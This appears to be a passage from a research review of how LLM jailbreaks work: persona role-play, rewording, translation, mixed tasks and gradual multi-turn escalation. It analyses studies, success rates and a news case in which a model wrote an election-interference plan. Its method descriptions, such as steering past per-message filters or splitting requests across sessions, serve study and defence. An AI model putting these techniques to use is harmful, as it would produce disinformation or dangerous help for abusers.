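where the sum runs over all the characters. Take just two: the assistant, which refuses the Tarnwick request 98% of the time, and the unscrupulous reporter, who refuses 5% of the time. With all the weight on the assistant, refusal has a probability of 0.98. If the role-play cuts the assistant's weight to 14%, refusal falls to 0.14 × 0.98 + 0.86 × 0.05, or about 0.18. But if the user had picked a scrupulous reporter who also refuses 98% of the time, the probability would have stayed at 0.98 however far the weight moved. A successful role-play has to move the model away from the assistant and also towards a character who would say the forbidden thing.

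The formula is only a rough guide. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the characters exist as distinct things inside a model, and they wrote mainly about models before safety training. They also reject the common view that DAN is the real model, exposed by the jailbreak. Training on human writing of every kind lets a model produce disagreeable characters, but they don't regard any of these as the real model.

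### Locating the assistant inside the model

More recent work has looked for the assistant character in models' internal activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open-weight models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost. For each model, they averaged the activations for each role, then averaged across roles, and subtracted the result from the average for the model's ordinary replies. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie near the assistant end, while ghost and bard lie far from it.

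This axis closely matches the main way in which the roles differ. Much of it predates safety training. In Gemma 2 27B, the main directions of difference were almost the same before and after post-training. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model to one region of a space of characters but ties it there only loosely.

They then tried 1,100 pairs of a persona and a harmful question. The models gave harmful replies to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the pairs, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the question alone. These rates probably overstate what a chat user could achieve, because the researchers put the persona in the system prompt. When Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, a role-play text failed completely as a user's message but often worked as a system prompt.

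Adding the assistant direction while the models ran made harmful replies much rarer, and the models mostly gave harmless answers rather than refusing. For example, a model playing an eco-extremist proposed a boycott where it had previously suggested vandalism. The assistant end of the axis therefore seems to encode some of the model's harmlessness as well as its manner of speaking.

In a separate experiment, the models first answered an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful question. The further the first answer lay from the assistant, the more often the second was harmful. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounts for about 15 to 27 percent of the variation. Much of the rest depends on the character. An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, as the formula above would predict.

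Models also drift from their default assistant character when nobody is attacking them. Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. Coding and writing help kept the target models close to their default character. Conversations about emotional troubles or the nature of AI moved them well away from it, and requests for a particular authorial voice had a similar effect. How close a model stayed to its default character depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on how close it had been before. This may be why DAN prompts so often include reminders to stay in character.

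A related method focuses on single character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can use a description of a trait to extract a direction for it, called a persona vector, which they can use to monitor or suppress the trait. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* applied the method to models deliberately trained to be "evil", some of them only when a trigger appeared. Successful persona jailbreaks strongly activated the "evil" vector, while failed direct requests left it near its normal level. However, the researchers measured activation during the replies, so part of the difference may reflect the harmful text the model was writing. Lu and colleagues' two-step test avoids this problem, and it used models that had not been trained to misbehave.

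It is less clear how the persona relates to refusal. Chua and colleagues' persona attack weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong, which suggests that the role acts directly on refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found a separate persona direction in models that do not use the transformer design behind most chatbots. In one test, the attack success rate was 38.0% after strengthening the refusal direction alone, 79.5% after removing the persona direction alone, and 17.5% after doing both. The role-play pushed partly against refusal in these models, but the persona and refusal directions were aligned in the transformers tested, so the same remedy may not work there.

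Some of the uncertainty comes from comparing requests that differ in too many ways. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) sets out a stricter design that pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and puts both through the same role-play. It includes only cases in which the model refuses the harmful request without the role-play, because otherwise there is no refusal for the role-play to reverse.

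### Using and mentioning harmful words

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who announces that the water in Tarnwick is poisoned is using those words to make a claim, while someone who quotes a rumour that "the water is poisoned" is only mentioning them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) found that automated systems that miss this distinction suppress people who quote harmful claims to rebut them, and that teaching the systems the distinction helps.

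Role-play may also exploit the distinction between using text and mentioning it. *Evaluating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Modern Large Language Models* (Perel, 2025) suggests that a model may treat forbidden text in a story as mere mention. Perel made 320 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, using prompts that the two models had written. Plain requests almost never worked, and requests set inside a novel or another innocent-looking scenario worked best. This is a small study by one author, and it doesn't test whether the use-mention distinction explains the results. Competing objectives could also produce this result, because the model also has an instruction to write good fiction.

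Attributing text to a fictional character reduces the harm of some kinds of text more than others. When one character in a novel insults another, nobody outside the book is harmed, because the harm of an insult depends on who says it to whom, and both people are invented. A false news report does harm when people read it as news, and that can happen whoever is supposed to have written it, because someone can copy the text without its quotation marks and fictional byline.

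Tian and Rizoiu, both at the University of Technology Sydney, first published their test with the marketer's simulation in September 2025, in The Conversation's *How we tricked AI chatbots into creating misinformation, despite ‘safety’ measures* (2025). Their university's republished version, UTS's *How we tricked AI chatbots into creating misinformation* (2025), reports that the model wrote posts for several platforms that falsely presented the Australian Labor Party's policy on retirement savings as a kind of inheritance tax. Anyone could have published the posts unchanged, since the simulation existed only in the prompt.

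The test was informal, and Tian and Rizoiu said they had not yet published the experiments in a peer-reviewed journal. They wrote that several popular models behaved the same way, but they named none of them and gave no counts. One refusal followed by one success could partly be luck, given how much replies vary. The new framing also changed several things at once by calling the task a simulation, giving the model a job and asking for general strategy and best practice. The marketer's role may have mattered most, because marketers write persuasive posts, or it may have added nothing. The article is good evidence that the jailbreak was possible in 2025, but it gives little indication of how often it worked.

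### Writing as someone and writing for someone

The word "persona" can also mean a description of the reader, as in "write this for parents of young children in Tarnwick", rather than a character for the model to play, as in "answer as a retired water engineer". Propagandists can use an audience persona to tailor arguments and vocabulary, but the model still speaks as the assistant, so the mechanism described above gives no reason to expect fewer refusals. If naming an audience does reduce refusals, there must be another cause, perhaps that the request looks more like ordinary marketing.

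One prompt can contain both kinds of persona. If a study varies them together, its results cannot show which one overcame the refusal and which one made the text more persuasive. The two may also need different defences, because a safeguard that keeps a model close to its assistant character could block the false engineer but have no effect on a request that only describes the parents.

### The case against banning role-play

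People have good reasons to ask a model to take on a character, and a developer who tried to stop these attacks by training it never to do so would block those uses too. Novelists need villains, and a public health office might want its staff to practise on a simulated caller who believes the water rumour. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and stories, so a filter broad enough to catch the attacks would also catch many ordinary prompts.

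Safety training already limits how well models can role-play. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how convincingly leading models could play characters ranging from the virtuous to the villainous. Their portrayals became less faithful as the characters became less moral, and they had most trouble with deceit, manipulation and selfishness. The study warns of consequences for art, education and social science. Its findings are compatible with the high success rates of persona jailbreaks, which measure something different, since a model can play a liar unconvincingly and still write a usable false report.

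The objection is stronger against a complete ban than against narrower measures. Lu and colleagues tried one narrower measure, which they call activation capping. At each of several layers, the software measures how far the model's internal numbers extend along the Assistant Axis. It raises any value below a set minimum to that minimum and leaves other values unchanged. In the two models they tested, this cut harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores for general knowledge, mathematics, following instructions or emotional intelligence.

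None of those tests measured the quality of fiction, however, and a cap that keeps a model near its assistant character could well make its villains even duller. If a 60% cut were applied to the lowest success rate that Lu and colleagues reported, 65.3%, about a quarter of the attacks would still succeed.

Another option is to allow the role and judge the resulting text. The chatbot could then write the villain of Tarnwick, his motives, his lies to the neighbours and the panic that follows, and decline only the complete newspaper article that could deceive readers outside the novel. This would still frustrate a novelist who wanted the article in the book, but the novelist could write those few paragraphs without help.

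## Indirect reformulation and keyword avoidance

In an indirect reformulation, the chatbot answers as itself, and the user rewords the request and can change anything about it except its aim. For Tarnwick, that aim is a publishable news story saying that safe water is poisoned.

A user can reformulate a forbidden request in four main ways. They can replace a telltale word with a synonym or euphemism, keep the content but change the tone or grammar, or translate the request into another language or a code. They can also ask for a substitute task whose answer contains the forbidden text, such as a school worksheet that includes the whole Tarnwick report.

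### What the safeguards respond to

A keyword filter compares a request with a list of words, so it misses any synonym or language that the list leaves out. A guard classifier learns from labelled examples and does better with requests that resemble them. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested eight jailbreak methods against a language-model filter. Requests that looked like normal user queries tended to pass more often than those with obvious oddities. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that guard models can also learn to rely on a surface cue that their training data never contradicted.

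The chatbot's own refusals may depend on typical phrasings for a similar reason, a case of mismatched generalisation. If most of the harmful requests in safety training share a vocabulary and style, a model can learn to refuse requests with that vocabulary and style. The replies used in training also affect what a model refuses. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that models trained on a stock refusal sentence followed by an explanation refused more harmless requests than models trained on the explanation alone.

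### Single words

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how much a single word affects refusals in eight open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. They added one alarming but irrelevant word to harmful requests that all the models had answered at least some of the time. Refusals rose by between 10 and 49 percentage points. In one model, refusals rose even for requests where the model could identify the irrelevant word when asked in a separate chat.

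They then took harmful requests that the models refused and replaced the most alarming word in each with a harmless-sounding synonym. This lowered refusals by 8 to 23 points, but the measured harmfulness of the replies rose by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the lost refusals therefore did not become successful jailbreaks, perhaps because the new replies were mild or evasive. For about a quarter of the requests, no harmless-sounding synonym existed. Words that the researchers had chosen in advance as likely to reassure a model did not lower refusals.

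Models can also fail on requests that never contained an alarming word. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) tested six models on child safety and found that good behaviour in familiar harmful contexts often did not carry over to requests that seemed harmless. Adding a single word associated with harm made most models more careful. The added word may also have made the request seem more serious, so part of the change could be a reasonable response to the word's meaning.

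### Tone and grammar

In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote each of 512 harmful requests from three public collections in eleven styles, from flattering to threatening, while trying to keep the meaning. They used fixed templates for one set of rewrites and had GPT-4.1 write another freely. They sent the requests to 16 models and had GPT-4.1 judge the replies.

On the 200 HarmBench requests, the free rewrites raised the success rate from 7.0% to 64.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, from 9.0% to 28.0% for GPT-4o mini and from 1.5% to 7.0% for Qwen2.5-72B. The abstract reports the Llama result as a rise of 57 points.

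These figures appear to count a request as a success if any of the eleven versions worked. Averaged over the 16 models, the plain HarmBench requests succeeded 10.4% of the time and the free rewrites 36.1%. But the rates for individual styles ranged from 2.3% to 13.8% and averaged about 7.4%, slightly below the rate for the plain requests. Only three styles did better than the plain requests. Much of the rise to 36.1% seems to come from having eleven tries instead of one.

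Panda and Rai used a sampling setting that makes a model give nearly the same reply every time, so sending the plain request eleven times would have gained little. Rewriting the request in different styles gave an attacker new chances, even though few styles were reliably better than plain wording.

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by allowing ten tries for every version of a request. They changed only the grammar of 100 harmful requests and tested them on 16 open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The most effective of seven alternative forms raised the share of requests that succeeded at least once by 15 to 71 percentage points over the usual form. In three of the eight model families, the larger model was affected more, so size did not reliably protect models.

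A simple classifier trained to detect harmful requests from the models' internal representations was about 70% accurate whatever the grammatical form. The representations therefore seemed to encode harm equally well in a form that the models failed to refuse. The training data probably caused these failures, since between 59% and 87% of the requests in three public collections of post-training data, depending on the training stage, had the same grammatical form.

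To test this, Klerings and colleagues trained a Llama model twice, each time from a version without safety training. When all the safety examples had the usual form, the most effective alternative form succeeded on 85% of harmful requests. When the examples had varied forms, that same alternative succeeded on 8%, but the success rate of harmful requests in the usual form rose from 0% to 23%. The experiment used only a tenth of the full training set, and a larger set might reduce this increase.

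### Language and encoding

Translation can change every word of a request without changing its meaning. *LSR* (2026) tested models on matched harmful requests in English and four West African languages. The models refused about 90% in English but only 35% to 55% in the other languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found a similar drop in refusals for languages with little training data. The models still answered harmless requests in these languages, and their internal representations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but, as with grammar, this distinction did not reliably lead to refusal.

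*SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares English and Somali, stresses that a missing refusal does not by itself mean a jailbreak succeeded. The model may have misunderstood the request or written something useless. The translation attack described earlier is an extreme example, because its success rate collapsed once a model rated the content of the replies.

Poor comprehension can also make a model look safe. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) gave ten models harmful requests in seven languages, along with a tool they could use. When the models did not use the tool, only 2.0% of their replies were harmful. But among the smaller models, refusals made up 65.5% of the replies without tool use in Lao and 54.1% in Haitian Creole. In some of the other replies, the models could not understand the language or answer in it.

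Translation therefore works best in a language that the model knows well but its safety training barely covers. Similarly, encoded requests worked better on GPT-4 than on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Developers' figures may not show such gaps. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026), which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that 94.67% of replies to harmful requests were harmless without a system prompt, compared with 99.53% with the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service. Both figures pool seven widely spoken languages, including English, Hindi and Mandarin, so a weakness in one of them would be hard to see, and a weakness in Lao, which is not included, would not appear.

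### When rewording makes a different request

Substitute tasks are the hardest to tell apart from honest requests, because the user may really want the substitute. One user might ask for a news report saying that the water in Tarnwick is poisoned. Another might ask for an example of a false report like this for pupils in a media-literacy class to critique, and a third for an analysis of why such reports persuade people.

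Reformulated requests can be tested in the same way as other jailbreaks, by comparing the reply with the original request. If a complete and good answer to the new request would not fulfil the original aim, the user has made a different request, and answering it is not a jailbreak. The analysis might teach a propagandist something, but it is clearly not a jailbreak because it contains no story to publish.

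Whether the classroom example is safe depends on what the chatbot writes. If it writes a polished report and the word "example" appears only in the request, the text is the same as the forbidden report, even if the teacher is honest. If the chatbot labels the errors within the text, or makes the story too absurd for anyone to believe, the result can serve the lesson without being of much use as news. A chatbot can therefore often help the teacher without working out whether the teacher is real.

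Anthropic describes how Mythos 5.1 responded to a request for a novel scene with a deceptive phone call about polling places. The model worked on the scene but declined to write the caller's script, explaining that the script would work just as well outside the novel.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of requests, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. High-level answers to the ambiguous versions were often unsafe even though they left out practical steps. Replies that turned the request into a safer task and then answered it concretely were unsafe much less often. This favours giving the teacher a labelled example over a vague discussion of false news. The test covered fraud and harassment but had no separate category for disinformation.

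Even if a model interpreted every request correctly, people would still disagree about whether it should answer some of them. Xu, Ying and colleagues surveyed users about everyday requests that could have a good or a bad purpose, and the users differed on whether a model should respond.

Stating a purpose can also make a model less willing to comply. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more often when told that a request was for a lawyer or a supreme court. Paraphrases of the claim also increased refusals, so its meaning mattered, but the size of the effect depended on the wording. One model, Apertus, refused 34 requests with one version of the lawyer's claim and 57 with another.

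### Disinformation without a dangerous word

Disinformation is harder to identify from its wording than a request for weapon instructions. Such a request has to mention the weapon somehow, and the instructions are dangerous whoever asked for them. The sentence "The tap water in Tarnwick is poisoned", however, is important news if it is true, may be satire on a comedy website, and is disinformation if someone knowingly publishes it as fact when the water is safe. To tell which it is, a reader has to know whether the water is poisoned, where the sentence was published and what the publisher intended.

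The chatbot refused the plain Tarnwick request because it openly asked for false news. Without the word "false", a local reporter or the town council might make the same request in a real emergency. The chatbot may have no way to check the water, and if it refused every such request, it would also refuse to help with genuine warnings. A person who wants disinformation rarely needs a harmless-sounding synonym, because the request is harmful only if the news is false, and the user doesn't have to mention that.

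When the chatbot's training data covers the subject of a claim, such as a national party's published policy, the chatbot is more likely to detect a falsehood, however the request is worded. But the training data may not cover local or recent events, and a misleading story can consist entirely of true statements.

Users can also split a larger campaign into tasks that look like ordinary work. Anthropic tests for this with 16 influence-operation scenarios, in which parts of the harmful work look like debugging code, classifying posts or editing copy. The simulated user gradually reveals the deceptive aim, which a real user could keep hidden.

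Panda and Rai tested GPT-4.1 as an automated judge against human labels on 400 replies. It missed unethical replies in 6.0% of cases, typically ones involving misinformation or subtle persuasion. Studies that rely on such judges may therefore undercount successful disinformation jailbreaks.

### Would better understanding of intent be enough?

Rewording might stop mattering once models can work out what a user is trying to do, and recent results give this some support. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, without a system prompt, gave harmless replies 99.67% of the time to 300 election-related requests that broke Anthropic's rules. The model refused none of 300 permitted requests. It also generally kept refusing when a user repeatedly reframed a request.

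*Lumen-bench* (2026) paired harmless tasks with similar harmful ones, such as paying an authorised invoice and paying a bribe. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 harmless runs and took no harmful action in the matching harmful ones. This shows that a capable model can tell similar tasks apart by their purpose, at least when the harmful task is stated openly.

Results with disguised or ambiguous requests are less encouraging. In a test that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Uppaal and colleagues found that paraphrasing ambiguous requests changed how models behaved. In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) asked the image generator gpt-image-2 for pictures of signs with harmful messages. They chose 300 requests that had failed once and sent them again. The plain versions produced an image 16.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% for reworded versions that conveyed the same message.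 The plain rate was low because these requests had already failed once; on 100 randomly chosen requests, the rates were 78% for plain versions and 91% for reworded ones.

Understanding a request and refusing it are also separate steps. *HarmThoughts* (2026), which classifies harmful passages in models' written reasoning, distinguishes between passages that acknowledge a request is harmful but override the refusal, and passages that present the request as harmless. Better understanding should help with the second kind, but it would do little about the first, or about the models in the grammar and language studies that detected the harm and answered anyway.

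Newer models are not always harder to persuade. Anthropic's reviewers judged Mythos 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate, such as an academic exercise. When one user kept asking for a list of invented political supporters, the model kept refusing, but its refusals described how someone could compile one. If a request for the Tarnwick report reads exactly like one from an honest reporter, even a very capable model cannot determine the user's intent from the text.

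## Mixed, contradictory and chained instructions

A user can also state the forbidden request plainly and change what surrounds it. In mixed instructions, the user puts the request in the same message as legitimate tasks, whereas in chained instructions, the user works toward the forbidden result over several steps.

### Several tasks in one request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to do five jobs for a town newsletter: correct the spelling in a notice about the swimming pool, shorten a bakery's advertisement, write a false news report saying that Tarnwick's tap water is poisoned, translate the library's opening hours, and suggest a title for the page. The chatbot might do all five, even though it refuses to write the report when asked for that alone.

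One possible cause is distraction, since the forbidden task is only a small part of the model's input. For example, a simple filter might score each job from 0 (harmless) to 1 (clearly forbidden) and block the request if the average score is at least 0.5. If the four legitimate jobs score 0.05 each and the false report scores 0.9, the average is 0.22 and the request passes. A filter that used the highest score would have blocked it. Real guard classifiers don't calculate these averages, but one trained mostly on single-purpose requests may also classify a message by its overall content.

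*Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choio and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Saiem and colleagues that embedded forbidden prompts in a chain of prompts within a single query. This worked substantially better than single prompts on both open and closed models, apparently because of how the models divided their attention among the parts of the query. Attention is the process that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one.

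The order of the jobs may matter too. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. If the chatbot follows the order of the newsletter list, it writes the pool notice first and reaches the false report partway through a helpful reply, where safety training has less influence. Qi and colleagues tested one harmful request at a time, so their results support this explanation only indirectly.

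Mixed instructions also create competing objectives. If a list contains four harmless jobs and one harmful one, refusing the whole list means refusing harmless requests, which developers train models not to do. The conflict is weak, because the chatbot can do the four harmless jobs and decline the fifth. It helps the user only if the model treats the list as a single task to accept or refuse. The user can strengthen the conflict by making the jobs depend on each other, for example by asking for a page title that matches the lead story.

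A chatbot may also comply in part. It might decline to write the report but still supply a headline for it, or a quotation from a worried official. Instructions for building a weapon may be useless with a step missing, but a headline saying that the water is poisoned is already a complete false claim, and the user can write the rest of the report.

Strict scoring can miss this kind of success. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people attack models by hand and rated an attempt partially successful if the reply answered only some parts of a harmful request. Another tester then started from scratch, and only full successes counted towards the final rate. That rule makes sense for technical instructions, but under it the Tarnwick headline would count as a failure.

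Adding more to a request doesn't reliably make it harder to refuse. Bugnot and colleagues took twelve simple ways of altering a prompt, such as paraphrase, translation and role-play, applied all 132 ordered pairs of them to 520 harmful prompts, and tested the results on three models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek. Most pairs did no better than the stronger alteration alone, often because one interfered with the other, and only a small fraction worked better together. Each pair disguised a single request rather than combining several tasks, so the result provides little evidence about the newsletter list itself.

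### Spreading the aim over several messages

A model's context includes its own earlier replies in the conversation, so what the user has already obtained helps shape its next answer.

In gradual escalation, each message goes slightly further than the last and builds on the model's previous reply. Splitting divides a prohibited request into parts that look harmless separately and that the user can combine afterwards. Contradictory instructions give the model rules it cannot follow all at once, arranged so that the easiest way to resolve the conflict is to comply with the prohibited request.

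Gradual escalation can get past a filter that reads one message at a time. Suppose a user mentions that the water in the small town of Tarnwick is fine and asks what a contamination warning usually contains. The next message asks for a sample warning for a small town, and the last asks the chatbot to turn the sample into a news report about Tarnwick. The filter blocks any message that scores 0.5 or more, but these score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so all three pass. A judge that reads the whole conversation might score it at 0.8 and block it, because the first message shows that the news report would be false.

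Combining the three scores would be a poor substitute for reading the conversation. If each score were an independent probability that the user has a forbidden aim, the combined probability would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.66, which is also enough to block the request. But the same rule would give 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, for twenty ordinary messages that score 0.05 each, so any conversation would look like an attack if it went on long enough.

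Splitting a request across several conversations can defeat even a judge that reads the whole of each one. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis by Cisco's threat-intelligence group Talos, examined prompt logs that malicious users had left behind. Some of these users had split risky work across several sessions and files, which Talos found to be an effective way around the safeguards. Many others got past the safeguards simply by claiming to own the systems they were targeting. The logs mostly concern malicious software and come from people careless enough to leave them, so they show that splitting happens in practice but not how often it works.

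In one of these cases, a model helped a user build an attack tool, and its objections grew stronger as the purpose became clear. By then it had already supplied a basic version, which a refusal later in the chain could not take back.

Splitting a request also makes it harder to say what counts as a jailbreak. Each reply on its own may fall short of the original aim, so the judge has to compare the combined replies with the original request. Suppose a user gets a blank template for a water warning in one session and a description of Tarnwick in another, then adds the claim about poison by hand. The user now has a false report, but this isn't a jailbreak because the chatbot wrote nothing forbidden. It would be a jailbreak if the combined replies contained the false story.

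### What the earlier turns change

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, the best-known form of gradual escalation. The user starts with a general question about a subject and moves towards the forbidden content mainly by referring to the model's replies. The researchers, all at Microsoft, compare it to the "foot-in-the-door" technique in psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

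The researchers first tried the method by hand on seven chat systems and models, with at most four attempts at each of ten tasks. It failed in one of the 70 combinations of system and task, although in two others a filter caught the text after the model had written it. The method succeeded on every system for the three misinformation tasks, which covered climate change, vaccines and an election. When the model refused a message, the researchers usually edited the message and sent it again, which removed the refusal from the conversation history given to the model.

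They then automated the attack and ran it ten times on each of 50 harmful requests. On average, 56.2% of the runs against GPT-4 succeeded, and 98% of the requests succeeded at least once. Later papers tend to quote the 98% figure, but it applies to a user willing to start again up to nine times.

In a milder experiment that shows what the earlier turns contribute, Russinovich and colleagues tried to get Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. In successive messages, they asked for a short history of English profanity, a history of that word, and a paragraph using "it". They estimated compliance from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" rather than "I", which is how this model usually starts a refusal.

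When the conversation began with the first message, a question that contained no forbidden request, the model complied with the second message 99.99% of the time and with the third 99.9% of the time. Without the first message, it complied with the second only 36.2% of the time and, when it did, with the third 17.3% of the time. A user who skipped the opening question would therefore have succeeded in about 6% of conversations (0.362 × 0.173).

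The researchers also changed the last message to name "the f-word" instead of saying "it". Compliance fell below 1%, even with both earlier messages in place, so the attack also depended on keeping the telltale expression out of the final request. Gradual escalation overlaps with indirect reformulation here, because the earlier replies let the user replace that expression with a pronoun.

Russinovich and colleagues then gave the model its own previous reply one sentence at a time. Each added sentence generally made compliance more likely, except where a sentence mentioned that the word was controversial. When they removed the most influential sentence, the probability of compliance still rose to 100%, so no single sentence was responsible. The test covered one word on one model from 2023, and swearing is a much smaller breach than a false report about poisoned water.

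*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined models' internal representations to explain why these attacks work. The study used simple classifiers, trained on these representations, to distinguish harmful from harmless single-turn examples. They were 99.7% accurate on a Llama model and 99.9% accurate on a version with "circuit breakers", a defence that disrupts the internal patterns associated with harmful output. In Crescendo conversations, however, the models represented their output as less harmful than when a single message stated the same aim. The study suggests that each step stays within what the model represents as benign, until the context contains everything needed for the forbidden text.

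If this explanation is right, gradual escalation works differently from the persona attack that Chua and colleagues studied, which weakened only the refusal signal and left the harm signal strong. Alternatively, the harm signal may still be present in a form that the classifiers miss. They were trained on single-turn examples, and the model's activations in a long conversation may differ from those in a short one in ways unrelated to harm.

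Dividing a jailbreak into turns may not be essential to its success. *M2S* (2025) condensed multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts, which succeeded about as often as the original conversations or more often. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that messages that looked benign alone became effective in conversation, and that success rose with the number of turns. This seems to conflict with *M2S*, but *MultiBreak* compared its conversations with single prompts that a different method had generated for the same aims, so the wording changed along with the number of turns. *M2S* kept more of the attack the same, so it better tests whether the turns themselves matter.

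It also fits how a chatbot works, since the model receives the whole conversation as one context. A live conversation still has a practical advantage, because the user can use each reply to decide what to try next. *M2S* began with finished conversations, so someone had already worked out the steps.

### Tests by people and on commercial models

Li and colleagues tested four defences that had done well against automated, single-message attacks. For each harmful result, up to three experienced testers had 30 minutes each to obtain it through an ordinary chat window. They succeeded 70.4% of the time against one commercial defence, although its developers had reported a rate of 0% for automated attacks. Against the three others, their success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending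 on the defence.

The testers used more than one turn in 91.62% of the successful attacks. They were not limited to one message, so this figure shows how skilled people choose to work. Some of the same attacks might have worked in a single turn. The comparison with automated attacks also cannot separate the effect of human judgement from the effect of extra turns, because the testers had both.

Automated multi-turn attacks are hard to compare for a similar reason. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, compared five of them with the same limits on turns, retries and sampled strategies. The ranking changed substantially, and some methods lost much of their advantage once they could no longer search for longer than the others. Changing the judge also altered the success rates. With these conditions held equal, most of the remaining variation came from how an attack wrote its messages.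 Its rules for revising a message or going back gave moderate gains. Repeated random tries with one fixed strategy could do as well as elaborate methods for inventing new ones, so a high multi-turn success rate may partly reflect repeated attempts.

Cisco, the networking and security company, has published a larger comparison of commercial models. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from five companies with 2,006 single prompts each and a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The report, dated 27 May, gives success rates that include the following:

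| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

A low attack success rate on single prompts does not guarantee a low rate in conversation. But extra turns do not help the attacker against every model, since the three Amazon Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-prompt attacks. Turning on reasoning roughly halved the multi-turn success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast, which is a reason to doubt that longer reasoning generally makes a model easier to disrupt.

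The single prompts and the conversations were separate sets of attacks, so the difference between the two columns doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns. Cisco had also chosen its prompts partly for their high success rates. Conversations contained about 4.8 attacks on average, and the multi-turn figures count attacks, so the share of conversations that produced something forbidden could be higher. The system prompts and filters of a finished product could lower the rates, but Conley and Chang tested the models without them.

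The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Cisco's researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. The article also gives success rates of 8% to 88%. These match the multi-turn range in Cisco's May report, which covered many kinds of harmful request, so they should not be read as rates for biological weapons. Amy Chang of Cisco said that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user.

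### The Transformer investigation

The clearest recent case of a long chained jailbreak appears in the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker's investigation *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (2026). The news site Transformer published it on 21 October 2026, less than two weeks before the US midterm elections. It describes a conversation in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an 11-page plan for a covert social media operation aimed at those elections.

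The conversation ran to nearly 50,000 words over several days. It began with an alternative history of Iceland, moved from sixteenth-century geopolitics to modern American elections, and led Claude to write increasingly detailed fictional accounts of foreign interference. When the user questioned how well the ideas would work, Claude defended or revised them, and it later produced the plan.

The user combined several techniques. The fictional setting resembles a substitute task, and the gradual move from an invented past to a real election is escalation. The questions about effectiveness are harder to classify. They look like an editor's ordinary comments, but they made the model improve the forbidden result, so the user did not need to know how. The document was nominally hypothetical, but that does not limit its use.

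An anonymous source, who had earlier jailbroken Claude to produce sexual content, alerted Transformer to the weakness. Transformer then used the same techniques on a separate account and got a similar result, so the source's account history or saved settings are unlikely to explain what happened. This is still a single case with one replication on one model, and it gives no success rate. Transformer withheld the exact prompts to make the attack harder to copy, which also prevents other researchers from checking which steps mattered.

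Opus 4.6 was an older model by October, but paying users could still choose it. In April, Anthropic had reported that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 90% and 94% of simulated multi-turn influence operations, respectively. Stokel-Walker notes that these figures are not directly comparable with a test of Opus 4.6. Cisco measured a 16.20% success rate for multi-turn attacks on Opus 4.6 across all subjects, so a patient user's success is not surprising. Improvements in a newer model do little to stop such a user while the older one is still available.

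This took much more effort than the quarter of an hour that Li and colleagues' testers typically needed. Someone with several days to spare could perhaps have drafted a plan without Claude. The investigation shows that the safeguards failed, but measuring how much the model helped would require comparing the plan with what the same person could write alone.

### Does contradiction confuse a model?

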